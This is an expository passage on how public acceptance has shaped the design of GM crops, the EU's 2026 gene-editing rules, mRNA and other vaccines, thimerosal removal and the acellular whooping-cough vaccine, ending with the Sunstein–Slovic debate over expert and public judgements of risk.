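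No company has sold seed of this kind. In 2000, members of the Convention on Biological Diversity, a UN treaty, recommended that governments not approve even field trials for the time being. The pledge ended the dispute about sterile seed, but Monsanto went on using contracts and patent lawsuits to stop farmers replanting its GM seed. In 2013 the US Supreme Court upheld its patent against an Indiana soybean farmer.

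### Using genes from crossable species

Another common objection is that moving genes between unrelated species is unnatural. In the 2000s some plant scientists proposed treating *cisgenic* plants differently, because their added genes come only from the same species or one that can cross with it.

The best-known example is an apple that resists scab, a fungal disease that growers control by repeated spraying. Some wild crab apples have a gene for resistance. Breeders have crossed it into eating apples, but the first offspring also bore small, sour fruit, and removing the unwanted genes took decades. Swiss researchers instead inserted the resistance gene into Gala, a popular variety, and used an enzyme to remove the antibiotic-resistance marker.

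Cisgenic breeding limits developers to a much smaller choice of genes, which excludes the bacterial genes that protect most commercial GM maize and cotton from insects. Resistance that depends on one gene from a wild relative may also fail if the fungus evolves. For most of this period, companies that accepted these limits gained no legal advantage in Europe, because cisgenic and transgenic plants needed the same approval.

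In the 2010 Eurobarometer, 55% of people supported the cisgenic apple and 33% supported the transgenic one. The cisgenic apple had majority support in 24 countries. Atlas of Science's *Public attitudes to GM food* describes an analysis of 15,650 respondents with similar results, 57.1% and 31.4%. In that analysis, the feeling that a technology is unnatural affected people's answers separately from the risks and benefits they saw in it.

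The gap may partly reflect how interviewers described the transgenic apple. They said its new gene came from another species "such as a bacterium or animal". Some people might object to an animal gene in an apple but accept one from another plant. Interviewers also told people that both apples would need less pesticide, which could explain why even the transgenic apple had more support than GM food in general.

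### Editing that leaves no foreign DNA

Gene editing can change a plant without adding a gene. CRISPR, the most widely used method, combines an enzyme that cuts DNA with a guide molecule that matches a chosen place in the plant's genome. When the cell repairs the cut, it often loses or gains a few letters of DNA, which can switch a gene off. *Update on Gene Editing in Agriculture in the EU* (Regnault-Roger, Thibier and Pezzotti, 2026) reports that Jennifer Doudna, one of CRISPR's inventors, compared the technique to a surgical scalpel.

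The cutting tools can still bring foreign DNA into the plant. Scientists often insert the genes for the enzyme and its guide, let the edit occur, and then select offspring that have kept the edit but not those genes. They can avoid inserting the genes by putting the finished enzyme and guide directly into plant cells, but growing whole plants from such cells is difficult in many crops.

Editing works best for changing genes that a plant already has, but this still allows many useful traits. Europe Sun's *EP adopts new genomic techniques for plants to boost innovation* lists low-gluten wheat, disease-resistant potatoes and drought-tolerant maize among the products on sale or in advanced development outside the EU.

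Leaving no foreign DNA in a crop removes one objection but makes the crop harder to trace, and opponents also want crops to be traceable. Some edits are identical to natural mutations, and no laboratory test can tell them apart. In July 2018 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that plants from the newer mutation techniques were not exempt from the GM rules, so leaving no foreign DNA gave breeders no easier route to the European market at that time.

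### What buyers would pay

For *Revisiting GMOs*, Delwaide, Nalley and colleagues tested whether these differences matter to people when they buy food. In a 2013 online survey, they asked 3,002 people in Belgium, France, the Netherlands, Spain and the United Kingdom what they would pay for rice. People in all five countries would pay extra to avoid rice with a GM label. In every country except Spain, they would pay significantly more to avoid GM rice than to avoid cisgenic rice.

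Consumers seem to find gene-edited food more acceptable than transgenic food but less acceptable than conventional food, at least in one experiment. In *A comparison of EU and US consumers' willingness to pay for gene-edited food* (2021), Marette, Disdier and Beghin asked 162 French and 166 US consumers to value apples that do not brown after cutting, and told them the trait could come from conventional breeding, gene editing or genetic modification. In both countries, people marked down the GM apples more than the edited ones. The markdowns were larger in France and came mainly from people who refused to buy biotech apples at all.

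Other results are less encouraging for editing. In *CRISPR versus GMOs*, a 2018 study of rice in five countries, Shew, Nalley and colleagues found that people valued edited and GM rice about equally, and both well below conventional rice. The share willing to eat both edited and GM rice ranged from 30% in France to 56% in the United States. Participants may not have known much about the difference, or may have cared more that scientists had altered the rice than about how they did it.

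The choices in all these studies were hypothetical. For *Acceptance of GM food* (2007), Knight and colleagues instead sold fruit at roadside stalls in six countries, labelled organic, conventional or "spray-free" GM. All of the fruit was actually conventional. Many customers, including in some European countries, chose the fruit labelled GM when it was the cheapest, so people who tell pollsters that they oppose GM food may still buy it if it is cheaper.

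### The EU regulation of 2026

On 17 June 2026 the EU adopted separate rules for plants made with *new genomic techniques* (NGTs), which here cover targeted editing and cisgenesis. According to the European Commission, the rules entered into force on 16 July 2026 but will apply only from 17 July 2028. The existing GM rules cover these plants until then and will continue to cover transgenic plants afterwards.

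*Regulation on plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques and their products* (European Parliament and Council of the EU, 2026) divides plants made with new genomic techniques (NGTs) into two categories. Category 1 covers plants that could also have arisen naturally or through conventional breeding. Once an authority has verified this, the GM rules no longer apply to them. All other NGT plants belong to category 2 and still need a risk assessment, an authorisation and a GM label, though regulators can ask for less data than they do for transgenic crops.

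To qualify for category 1, a plant must meet these limits:

- In an edited plant, each change may insert or replace at most 20 nucleotides (letters of DNA), or delete any number.
- Each protein-coding sequence may have at most three such changes, not counting those in introns and regulatory sequences, which do not themselves code for protein.
- In a cisgenic plant, breeders may add or swap in continuous stretches of DNA from crossable species. These must not interrupt the plant's own genes, unless the resulting combination already exists among crossable plants.
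- The total may not exceed 20 changes per single set of chromosomes. An ordinary apple, with two sets, could therefore have 40, and bread wheat, with six, could have 120.

Only the final plant matters, so breeders may temporarily insert foreign DNA, such as the genes for the tools that cut the plant's DNA, as long as they remove it.

A plant that tolerates herbicides or produces a known insecticidal substance cannot qualify for category 1, however small the genetic change. Such plants are still legal, but they go through category 2. The lawmakers' stated reasons concern risk, not public acceptance. For herbicide tolerance, they cite the concern that weeds could become resistant and farmers might need to spray more. For insecticidal substances, the concern is harm to pollinators and other useful insects.

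The first reason does not fully explain the rule. According to the same passage, herbicide-tolerant crops can cause these problems "regardless of the breeding technique", but the exclusion applies only to NGT plants. European farmers already grow herbicide-tolerant sunflowers bred by older methods without a GM authorisation.

Negotiations between the EU's institutions also help explain the exclusions. The Council of the EU's *Draft Statement of the Council's Reasons* (2026) describes them as "sustainability-related criteria". The Council, which represents national governments, accepted the herbicide exclusion from the European Parliament but rejected Parliament's demand for labels on category 1 food. Herbicide tolerance is closely associated with the first GM soy, so excluding it may also have made the law easier to defend in public, although neither document gives this as a reason.

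Public attitudes do appear elsewhere in the regulation. Organic farmers may not use plants from either category, pending further consideration of whether NGTs fit organic principles. A public database will list category 1 plants, partly to protect consumer trust, and the lawmakers want the Commission to monitor whether consumers accept NGT products.

### The critics' case

Six countries voted against the text in April 2026 and three, including Germany, abstained, according to Agence Europe's *EU Council adopts text governing use of new genomic techniques*. Five of the six explained their votes in statements attached to the Council of the EU's *Draft Regulation on plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques* (2026).

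Austria objects that category 1 plants will reach the market without a risk assessment and sees no scientific basis for the limits. Hungary complains that the law sorts plants by the type, size and number of genetic changes rather than by their new properties. This is a reasonable criticism of the limits as a measure of danger, because one small edit could make a plant produce more of a natural toxin, while 20 larger ones might have no effect.

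Supporters can reply that the same is true of conventional breeding, which produces many random mutations without a GM risk assessment. On their view, the limits only need to identify plants that conventional breeding could have produced. The two sides therefore disagree largely about whether conventional breeding is safe enough to be the standard. Category 1 plants must still meet the ordinary rules for seed and food. If an edit significantly changes a food's nutritional value or its level of undesirable substances, the food needs a safety assessment as a novel food.

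Critics also object to the labelling rules. Bags of category 1 seed must carry the words "NGT-1", but food made from the crop needs no such label, which is the main reason Slovakia voted against the law. Many opponents say they object to genetic engineering whatever its risks. A safety assessment would not satisfy people who hold that view, because they want to be able to avoid genetically engineered food.

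Patents worry some breeders who have no objection to gene editing. A company could patent an edited trait, such as heat tolerance, and restrict others from using plants that carry it. Arche Noah's *New survey 80 percent of Europeans say no to patents on plants* (2026) argues that this would strengthen the largest seed companies. Arche Noah campaigns against such patents, so its poll is weaker evidence than an independent one. However, the German Farmers' Association and the German Plant Breeders' Association have also raised concerns. The law requires applicants to disclose the patents they know of and provides for a voluntary code of conduct, but it does not limit what companies can patent.

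Slovakia and a coalition led by a German organic breeding association have each challenged the EU's new GMO rules in court, according to *Slovakia and German plant breeders sue the EU over new GMO rules* by GMWatch, which campaigns against GM food. The coalition includes breeders, food processors and traders, according to GMWatch's *Lawsuit filed with European Court of Justice against new genetic engineering regulation*.

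### How the rules steer breeders

The new categories give breeders a strong reason to choose some traits and methods over others, as a few possible projects show.

| Breeder's plan | Treatment from July 2028 |
|---|---|
| Switch off a wheat gene with a small deletion | Category 1 |
| Add a crab apple's scab-resistance gene to Gala without interrupting another gene | Category 1 |
| Make four small edits in one protein-coding sequence | Category 2 |
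| Change one letter of DNA so that a plant survives a weedkiller | Category 2 |
| Add an insecticide gene from a bacterium | Existing GM rules |

The time saved could be large. For a category 1 plant going straight to market, EFSA has 30 working days to report on a complete application and the Commission has another 30 to prepare a decision, about 12 weeks in all. AgbioInvestor estimates that the regulatory phase for a typical GM trait takes a little over eight years. That estimate includes safety studies and approvals in several countries, so the saving in Europe is smaller than the gap between these figures, but it would still matter a great deal to a small company.

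A breeder may therefore stop at three edits even if a fourth would improve the crop, or use a resistance gene from a wild relative even if an unrelated plant has a better one. The rules also favour resistance to disease and drought over the two traits found in most of the world's GM crops. Category 2 does offer incentives, including faster risk assessment for traits such as higher yield or lower water use, but herbicide-tolerant plants cannot receive them.

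Steering breeders away from a trait can reduce some technical risks and increase others. A crop that makes its own insecticide may harm useful insects, but so may the sprays farmers would otherwise use. Regnault-Roger and colleagues count the exclusions among the reform's limitations. The reform requires the Commission to monitor the exclusions' effects and allows it to propose changes.

Crops that win legal approval may still lack buyers. Most category 1 food will carry no label, so shoppers will have little chance to reject it, and the price experiments may be a poor guide to their behaviour. Supermarkets and food manufacturers will have more influence because they can use the database and seed labels to demand NGT-free supplies, much as British supermarkets removed GM ingredients in 1999.

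The rules may also change while a crop is in development. The court cases could overturn them, and the Commission can revise the genetic limits as scientific knowledge advances. It must also evaluate the whole law about five to ten years after the first decision under it. If that decision comes in late 2028, the evaluation will fall between about 2033 and 2038. A crop started today that takes ten years to develop would reach the market in the same period.

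## mRNA and other vaccines: changing the platform, the ingredients and the name

Vaccine developers can change an ingredient, as crop breeders did with marker genes, or replace the method by which a vaccine works. mRNA vaccines are a difficult case because many people object to the method itself, and that objection applies to every product built on it.

### How an mRNA vaccine works

Cells make proteins by copying a gene from DNA into messenger RNA (mRNA), a chain built from four chemical units. Structures called ribosomes read the chain three units at a time, and each triplet specifies the next building block of the protein, according to the US vaccine maker Moderna's annual report for 2025 (*Form 10-K*). An mRNA vaccine supplies a ready-made chain. In the COVID-19 vaccines, the chain codes for the spike protein on the virus's surface, and a tiny droplet of fat protects it and helps it enter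 cells. The chain does not enter the nucleus, where the cell keeps its DNA, and it breaks down after the cells have made the protein for a short time.

To target a new virus, an mRNA vaccine developer changes the sequence and keeps the same chemistry, fat droplet and factory. Moderna settled the sequence of its COVID vaccine within days of the virus's genome appearing in January 2020, and the first volunteer received a dose about nine weeks later. Flu vaccines could benefit from the same speed, because manufacturers grow most of them in eggs, which takes months. In *FDA reverses course, refuses to review Moderna’s application*, from the University of Minnesota research centre CIDRAP, infectious-disease specialist Robert Hopkins describes a season when experts had chosen the strains by April and a new variant emerged in June, too late for the egg-based vaccines.

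### Opinion and side effects since 2020

In September 2020, before a COVID vaccine existed, most American voters said they would not get one right away, according to CBS News' *Voters skeptical about potential COVID-19 vaccine* (2020). Many changed their minds, and by May 2023 about 81% of the population had received at least one dose, usually of an mRNA vaccine. Demand then dropped, and only about 23% of adults took the 2024–25 version.

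The parties differed from the beginning. In early 2021, 29% of Republicans said they would "definitely not" get vaccinated, and many of them mentioned the new technology or long-term side effects, according to *Halting mRNA Research Could Deepen the Public’s Distrust* (2025) by KFF, a US health policy research organisation. By July 2025, about 60% of Republicans said the same of that autumn's vaccine. The two questions are not equivalent, because few people had immunity in 2021 and most had some by 2025, so the later vaccine offered less benefit. That probably explains part of the rise, but not why the parties still differed so much.

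| KFF polls, 2025 | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| mRNA technology is "generally safe" | 52% | 15% |
| Don't know enough to say whether it is safe | 45% | 61% |
| Will get the COVID vaccine this autumn | about 70% | about 20% |

More people are unsure about the technology than reject it outright, even among Republicans, 23% of whom called it unsafe. Among all adults, 52% said they did not know enough, 32% thought it safe and 16% thought it unsafe. KFF found that by June 2026, 36% had heard the false claim that mRNA vaccines can change a person's DNA, down 9 points from April 2025, and that the share who called the claim "definitely false" had grown.

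The polls from autumn 2026 cover childhood vaccines, so they cannot show whether trust in mRNA has recovered. Gallup's *Perceived Importance of Childhood Vaccines Edges Up* (Brenan, 2026) reports that over seven in ten Americans support childhood vaccination. Attitudes are less favourable than in earlier decades, particularly among Republicans. YouGov (2026) found that 30% of Republicans say American children get too many vaccines. Yet KFF (2026) found high confidence in many long-standing childhood vaccines among supporters of both parties. Behaviour has worsened more clearly than opinion, with falling childhood vaccination rates and more exemptions from school requirements, according to KFF's *Midterm Election Update* (2026).

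The best-established serious side effect of mRNA vaccines is myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle. It mostly affects teenage boys and young men, usually within a week of the second dose. In 2021 US safety monitors recorded about 106 cases per million second doses of Pfizer's vaccine among boys aged 16 and 17. Most patients went to hospital, and most recovered. The rate was lower for later doses. For the 2023–24 vaccines, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) estimated about 27 cases per million doses in males aged 12 to 24, including cases of inflammation of the heart's lining.

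COVID can also cause myocarditis, and for most people infection is a greater danger to the heart than vaccination. Young men may be an exception. Among men under 40 in England, researchers estimated 97 extra cases per million after a second dose of Moderna's vaccine and 16 per million after a positive COVID test. In response to measured harm, several Nordic countries stopped giving Moderna's vaccine to young men in October 2021, and US officials later advised that an eight-week gap between doses might reduce the risk.

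Myocarditis cannot explain the original split between the parties, because many Republicans were already refusing the vaccine before doctors linked the condition to it. It also explains little of the refusal among Republicans over 50, whose risk is much lower than that of young men. It did give people who distrusted the vaccine one well-founded reason among several unfounded ones. People have received more than 6 billion doses of mRNA vaccines since 2020, and KFF reports no evidence that they alter DNA or cause widespread harm.

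### Cancelled projects, state bills and a refused application

Opponents of mRNA gained far more influence over developers in 2025, when Robert F. Kennedy Jr., a long-standing critic of vaccines, became US health secretary. In May his department, Health and Human Services (HHS), revoked a nearly $600 million contract with Moderna for a bird flu vaccine, according to The Cancer Letter's *HHS halts nearly $500M in mRNA-related vaccine contracts*. On 5 August HHS began winding down 22 more mRNA projects worth nearly $500 million. It ended contracts with Emory University and Tiba Biotech, removed mRNA work from other contracts, and rejected or cancelled proposals from companies including Pfizer and Sanofi. It allowed a few projects in their final stages to continue.

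Kennedy gave scientific reasons, saying the data showed that mRNA vaccines "fail to protect effectively against upper respiratory infections like COVID and flu" and that the money would go to safer and broader methods. Protection against catching COVID does fade within months, and new variants partly evade it, but the vaccines protect better against severe illness. A study led by the government's Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) estimated that the 2025–26 COVID vaccine cut hospital admissions and emergency visits for COVID by at least half. The CDC's acting director, Jay Bhattacharya, cancelled the study's publication in the agency's weekly report because of concerns about its methods, and a medical journal published it instead.

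A week after the cancellations, Bhattacharya, who also directs the National Institutes of Health, had given a different reason for abandoning mRNA. He wrote in a newspaper article that the technology had failed to earn the public trust that a vaccine for emergencies needs. This argument about public acceptance could be right even if Kennedy's scientific claims were wrong, but it is partly circular, because health officials influence how much people trust a vaccine. KFF expected the cancellations to add to public confusion.

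The public as a whole did not demand the decision either. Only 16% of adults thought mRNA unsafe, and The Washington Post's *RFK Jr. announces end to some mRNA contracts* (2025) describes months of pressure from anti-vaccine activists. A committed minority with allies in government seems to have influenced the decision more than average opinion did.

State legislatures were more resistant to change. CIDRAP's *Over 400 state vaccine bills, 9 new laws, 2 fed charters* summarises a New York Times count of more than 400 vaccine bills between August 2025 and July 2026. Of these, 209 aimed to weaken vaccination rules or public trust, and some of those targeted mRNA. Nine of the 209 became law, about 4%, and no state abolished its core requirements for children. A dozen states passed laws to protect childhood vaccination.

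In February 2026 the FDA then refused to review Moderna's application for its mRNA flu vaccine. The vaccine had worked better than a standard-dose flu vaccine in a trial of more than 40,000 people aged 50 and over. In the mRNA group, 2.0% became ill with flu, compared with 2.8% in the standard-dose group (AJMC, 2026). The relative reduction was 26.6%, and there were about eight fewer cases per 1,000 people vaccinated.

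The FDA's letter gave the choice of comparison vaccine as the only reason. The United States recommends stronger flu vaccines for people aged 65 and over, so a standard dose was easier to outperform in that group. The objection is scientifically reasonable but does not apply to people aged 50 to 64. The FDA had also told Moderna before the trial that a standard dose would be acceptable, although it preferred a stronger one for older people. A senior FDA official told reporters that mRNA was "an entirely novel platform" that deserved closer scrutiny. That remark suggests the technology may have influenced the decision, but it does not show that public opinion did.

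The FDA reversed its decision the same month. CIDRAP's *Double-reverse* reports that Moderna split its application by age, seeking full approval for people aged 50 to 64 and accelerated approval for those 65 and over, with another study to follow in the older group. The vaccine stayed the same. An FDA advisory panel backed it unanimously in June, and the agency approved it on 5 August 2026, exactly a year after HHS announced the cancellations. By then Moderna had missed the period when US buyers sign contracts for the 2026 flu season, and Reuters reports that analysts expect little revenue from the vaccine before the second half of 2027.

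Buyers may also hesitate. KFF's *As FDA Approves First-Ever mRNA Flu Vaccine For Older Adults* (2026) reports that most people aged 50 and over were unsure in 2025 whether mRNA vaccines were safe. After the panel's vote, some social media posts falsely suggested that all flu vaccines would soon use mRNA. Some people who believe this may refuse conventional flu vaccines too.

### What Moderna changed

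Moderna's documents describe a move towards other diseases and other countries. In *Moderna 2025 Shareholder Letter*, chief executive Stéphane Bancel (2026) says the company plans to use cash from seasonal vaccines to develop treatments for cancer and rare diseases. He mentions a "difficult environment in the U.S." and expects growth from partnerships in Britain, Canada and Australia, where Moderna has built factories. The annual report lists public and medical acceptance of mRNA products and the availability of non-mRNA alternatives among the factors that sales depend on.

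In an interview later that January, Bancel said more directly that Moderna did not plan to invest in new late-stage vaccine trials, because regulatory delays and a lack of official support were shrinking the US market, according to Bloomberg's *Moderna Curbing Investment in Vaccine Trials Due to US Backlash* (2026). Fierce Biotech's *Anti-vaccine sentiment pushes Moderna away from new late-stage infectious disease trials* notes that he stressed the word "new". Existing work, such as a norovirus vaccine trial, continued, and Moderna told the medical journalist Gounder that the retreat was only partial.

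The backlash does not account for all of Moderna's cuts. The company's operating expenses fell from about $11.1 billion in 2023 to $7.2 billion in 2024, before Kennedy took office, as demand for COVID vaccines shrank. Its research spending fell 31% in 2025, which Moderna attributes largely to the end of big respiratory vaccine trials, according to Fierce Biotech's *Moderna R&D spend shrunk 31% in 2025 amid major pipeline reorg*. The company has since recovered somewhat. Moderna (2026) reported a profit of $0.2 billion for the third quarter and raised its forecast for 2026 revenue growth from at most 10% to between 15% and 25%.

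The clearest effect on design is therefore which vaccines developers try to make. A company can still sell its existing mRNA vaccines, but it has less reason to start developing one that would depend on American buyers in ten years. Other funders can support some of these vaccines. In 2026 the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, an international fund, committed up to $50 million to a Moderna vaccine against the Bundibugyo species of Ebola, which was spreading in the Democratic Republic of the Congo.

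### A protein vaccine for people wary of mRNA

The most direct answer to distrust of mRNA is a vaccine that does not contain it. Novavax, another US company, makes the spike protein in moth cells, so the patient's cells do not have to make it. The company purifies the protein and adds a plant extract that strengthens the immune response. Protein vaccines were also familiar, because doctors had used one against hepatitis B since the 1980s.

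When US regulators authorised Novavax's vaccine in July 2022, the CDC's director urged people who had been waiting for a different technology to get vaccinated. The government had bought 3.2 million doses, but by May 2023 Americans had taken fewer than 100,000, out of about 677 million COVID vaccine doses in total. In Germany, where the vaccine arrived in early 2022, it made up only about one in a thousand COVID vaccine doses.

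However, Novavax's vaccine only reached the United States in July 2022. By then, most people who might have been open to persuasion had already had another vaccine, and those still unvaccinated had held out for a year and a half. They had also turned down Johnson & Johnson's vaccine, which used a harmless cold virus instead of mRNA and had been available since early 2021, although a rare clotting disorder had damaged its reputation. At first the United States allowed Novavax's vaccine only as a first course, so vaccinated people could not choose it as a booster. Some might have chosen it if it had arrived sooner.

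Demand for Novavax's protein vaccine was so low that mRNA was probably not the main obstacle for most refusers. Many also thought the COVID vaccines were rushed or unnecessary, or resented pressure to take them, and a protein vaccine addressed none of those objections. Nor did it fully remove the known risk of myocarditis, since regulators added a warning about it to Novavax's vaccine too. People who still wanted COVID vaccines seemed comfortable with mRNA. Moderna launched a new mRNA vaccine, mNEXSPIKE, in 2025, and its CEO, Stéphane Bancel, reports that it accounted for about 24% of COVID vaccinations at US pharmacies and other retailers that year.

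### Self-amplifying RNA in Japan

A technical improvement can create new objections. *Self-amplifying RNA* carries the code for a vaccine protein and for an enzyme that copies the RNA inside the cell. Each RNA molecule therefore produces more protein, so a smaller dose is enough. In November 2023 Japan fully approved Kostaive, a self-amplifying COVID vaccine developed by the US company Arcturus and sold in Japan by Meiji Seika Pharma. Each dose contains 5 micrograms of RNA, compared with 30 in Pfizer's vaccine.

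Because Kostaive's RNA copies itself, opponents claimed that it would multiply without limit and spread from vaccinated people to others, and a few businesses said they would turn vaccinated customers away. In August 2024 a Japanese society for nursing ethics published a statement that raised the same possibility. The RNA has no genes for a virus's outer shell, so its copies cannot form a virus that infects another person. The society also pointed out that no other country had approved the vaccine at the time, which was a more reasonable cause for caution.

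Meiji Seika Pharma responded with explanations and a defamation suit against a member of parliament who had compared Kostaive to a biological weapon. Sales in the first season still fell far short of its plans. The controversy may have contributed, but older people also had to pay part of the cost of COVID vaccination for the first time that season, and the vaccine came in 16-dose vials, which were awkward for small clinics.

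Engineers used the copying step in Kostaive to reduce the amount of RNA needed, but to opponents it made the vaccine sound like an infection. A developer choosing between the two RNA methods might reasonably accept a larger dose to avoid that association, although nobody knows how many people who refused Kostaive would have accepted an ordinary mRNA vaccine.

### Whole-virus vaccines and new names

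In May 2025 the US Department of Health and Human Services announced Generation Gold Standard, a $500 million programme for vaccines made by an older method, which uses whole viruses killed with a chemical. The first targets are flu and coronaviruses. A whole virus exposes the immune system to many proteins, which could give broader protection than a single protein. The department also says the method has a stronger safety record than mRNA.

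Manufacturers of whole-virus vaccines must grow large amounts of virus, so they would probably respond more slowly to a pandemic. Early whole-virus flu vaccines also caused more fevers in children than the partial-virus vaccines that replaced them. The programme's researchers may do better with modern methods, but they have yet to show that their vaccines outperform mRNA. Novavax's experience suggests that a familiar method may not persuade many people to get vaccinated.

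Developers of cancer treatments have kept using mRNA but changed the name. Moderna and Merck are testing intismeran, a product made separately for each patient. Scientists identify mutations in the patient's tumour and design an mRNA that codes for up to 34 of the resulting abnormal protein fragments, to train the immune system to attack cells that carry them. In a mid-stage trial in people whose melanoma had been removed, adding intismeran to Merck's drug Keytruda reduced the risk of recurrence or death by 49% over about three years.

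In December 2022 the companies called the product a "personalized mRNA cancer vaccine". By April 2023 they were calling it an "individualized neoantigen therapy", and Moderna now describes another of its cancer products as a "cancer antigen therapy". The change came after the disputes over COVID vaccines but two years before Kennedy took office, so his policies did not cause it. There is also a medical argument for the new name, because most people think of a vaccine as something healthy people take to prevent a disease.

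A new name can still have practical effects. HHS exempted uses of mRNA outside its vaccine programme from the 2025 cancellations, and a state ban on "mRNA vaccines" might not cover a therapy, depending on how legislators define the term. The experiment by Abdulla and colleagues showed that the name of an energy source can change people's choices even when the risk figures are the same. But a name that hides something people care about would be like the name "chemical facility" for what turned out to be a uranium plant in Louisiana. Intismeran is a milder case as long as doctors tell patients that it contains mRNA.

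### Removing thimerosal

The long-run results of redesigning a vaccine are easier to see in two older cases. Thimerosal is a preservative that is about half mercury by weight. Manufacturers added it to vials holding several doses, because each needle that enters a vial can introduce bacteria. In 1928, before such preservatives were standard, 12 Australian children died after receiving diphtheria vaccine from a contaminated bottle.

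In 1999 US officials added up the mercury in the vaccines given to infants and found that it could exceed a government safety guideline. The guideline was for methylmercury, the form found in fish, whereas the vaccine preservative thimerosal releases ethylmercury, which leaves the body faster. Nobody had found harm from thimerosal beyond minor reactions such as soreness and occasional allergy, but that July the Public Health Service and the American Academy of Pediatrics asked manufacturers to remove it as a precaution. By 2001 the routine vaccines for young children contained none or only a trace, apart from some flu vaccines.

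Removal was technically simple, though single-dose packages cost more and take up more refrigerator space. The announcement did more harm by leading some hospitals to stop giving any newborns the hepatitis B vaccine. A few of the babies who missed it had mothers who carried the virus.

Many parents also concluded that officials would not have removed a harmless ingredient, and a theory spread that thimerosal caused autism. The removal was a good test of this theory, and autism diagnoses kept rising among children born afterwards. A 2004 review by the US Institute of Medicine also rejected a causal link, but the fear persisted. In July 2025 HHS adopted a recommendation to remove thimerosal from all US flu vaccines, although only about 4% of doses still contained it.

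It is hard to say whether the 1999 decision was a mistake. Removing mercury from baby vaccines did not settle the dispute, but vaccination rates stayed high in the following years and might have fallen if officials had defended the ingredient.

President Trump proposed a similar concession in a 2026 executive order that calls for splitting the combined measles, mumps and rubella vaccine into three, given at separate visits. About half of parents mistakenly believe that spacing out vaccines is healthier for children, according to KFF. Separate vaccines would accommodate that belief, but children would wait longer for full protection, and no company has sold the separate vaccines in the United States since 2009.

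### The milder whooping-cough vaccine

Whooping cough, or pertussis, can kill infants. The first widely used vaccine contained whole killed bacteria, and around half of the children who received it developed a fever or a sore, swollen limb. About one dose in 1,750 led to a seizure, usually with fever and without lasting harm.

Parents also feared brain damage. In 1974 doctors in London described 36 children who had developed neurological illness after the vaccine, and newspapers and television reported that it caused brain damage. Later studies did not confirm this. In 2006 researchers tested 14 people whose brain damage had been attributed to the vaccine and found that 11 had mutations in a gene linked to severe childhood epilepsy. Fever from the vaccine may have triggered their first seizures, but the mutations would probably have caused the disease anyway.

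Fear of the whooping cough vaccine reduced uptake in Britain from nearly 80% to about 31% by 1978, and more than 100,000 people caught the disease in the epidemic of 1977–79. Japan temporarily suspended the vaccine in 1975 after two infants died following vaccination. In 1979 the country recorded about 13,000 cases and 41 deaths.

Japanese scientists designed a replacement, which Japan introduced in 1981. The *acellular* vaccine contains only a few purified proteins from the bacterium, and it causes far fewer fevers and seizures. After a critical television documentary in 1982 and many lawsuits, the United States adopted acellular vaccines too, and by 1997 health officials preferred them for all infant doses. Trials had shown good protection in the first years after vaccination, but most did not run longer than that.

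The weakness appeared when the first children to receive only acellular vaccines reached school age. In California, researchers found that the odds of catching whooping cough rose by about 42% with each year after the fifth dose. If the vaccine is 95% effective at first, a vaccinated child starts with 5% of an unvaccinated child's risk. After five years this rises to roughly 0.05 × 1.42⁵, or 29%, so effectiveness has fallen to 71%. Teenagers given four acellular doses as young children were nearly six times as likely to catch the disease as those given four whole-cell doses. Better testing and changes in the bacterium also contributed to the rise in US cases, which passed 48,000 in 2012, the most since 1955.

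A less effective vaccine can still protect more people if more of them take it. The share protected is roughly uptake multiplied by effectiveness. Suppose a good whole-cell vaccine stays 90% effective, which is somewhat generous because its protection fades too. At Britain's lowest uptake, it would protect 28% of children. An acellular vaccine that is 71% effective would protect 64% at an uptake of 90%. The whole-cell vaccine would protect more children only if its uptake exceeded about 71%.

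British uptake did recover to that level. Britain kept the whole-cell vaccine while doctors and officials campaigned for it, and by the early 1990s more than 90% of children were receiving it. So parents had come to accept the original design again, but this took over a decade and two large epidemics. Britain switched to an acellular vaccine only in 2004. Countries that had switched earlier kept the acellular vaccine, which is milder but protects for less time, and have since added boosters for teenagers and pregnant women.

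## Whether designers should follow public acceptance

The milder whooping-cough vaccine addressed parents' fears but protected children for less time. Whether a designer should accept such a loss depends on why people object and on how much weight their judgement deserves when experts disagree with it.

### The case for following the experts

In the late 1980s the US Environmental Protection Agency compared the public's ranking of health risks with that of its experts. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein recounts in *The Laws of Fear* (2001) that the public's top concerns included radioactive waste and radiation from nuclear accidents, which the experts did not rank at all. The public ranked indoor air pollution and radon last, though the experts rated both high. The agency noticed that its policies and budget seemed to follow the public's list.

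Sunstein uses the term "technocrats" for people who want regulators to follow the evidence, and he includes Stephen Breyer among them. In *Breaking the Vicious Circle* (1993), written before he joined the Supreme Court, Breyer argued that public alarm, reactions in Congress and cautious technical rules reinforce one another until agencies spend heavily on tiny risks. One example was a waste site in New Hampshire that was already clean enough for children to eat small amounts of its soil on 70 days a year. Burning the soil would have raised that to 245 days and cost another $9.3 million, but no children played there because the site was a swamp. Breyer wanted a small group of experienced civil servants to rank risks across the whole government and move resources to the larger ones.

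On this view, yielding to misplaced fear leads to avoidable deaths because the same money could prevent more deaths elsewhere, but this is true only if somebody would redirect the money. In New Hampshire a private company faced the cost, and nothing would have made it spend the savings on something like vaccinations. The argument is stronger when a feared technology and its replacement can both kill, because choosing the more dangerous one then directly causes more deaths.

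Much of Sunstein's evidence that people misjudge risk comes from Paul Slovic, who draws different conclusions from it. In one study, researchers told people that about 50,000 Americans died in vehicle accidents each year and asked them to estimate the deaths from 40 other causes. People overestimated deaths from tornadoes, botulism and homicide, and underestimated deaths from stroke, asthma and diabetes. Sunstein partly blames the *availability heuristic*, the habit of judging how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. The shortcut is often sensible, but it makes heavily publicised dangers seem common. Officials use it too.

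In another paper, Sunstein advises governments to inform frightened people instead of catering to excessive fear. Because fear is itself a harm, he makes an exception when information will not help and the benefits of acting exceed the costs.

### What death counts leave out

Slovic replies that most people mean more by "risk" than an expected number of deaths. In a 1979 study, Slovic and colleagues asked people to estimate how many deaths various activities and technologies would cause in an average year, and to rate how risky each one was. Nuclear power got the lowest estimate of deaths but the highest rating for risk, because people were worried about how bad a disastrous year could be.

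Concerns about fairness may explain part of the gap in the environmental rankings too. Radon seeps into houses from the ground, whereas companies and governments decide where to put radioactive waste. Someone could know that radon kills more people and still want the government to deal with the waste first. Fairness does not justify the guesses about tornadoes and asthma, because the number of people each one kills is a matter of fact.

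Slovic also argues that expert estimates contain value judgements. Between 1950 and 1970, accidental deaths in US coal mines fell sharply per ton of coal but rose slightly per worker. Whether mining became safer depends on which measure one thinks matters, and that is a value judgement.

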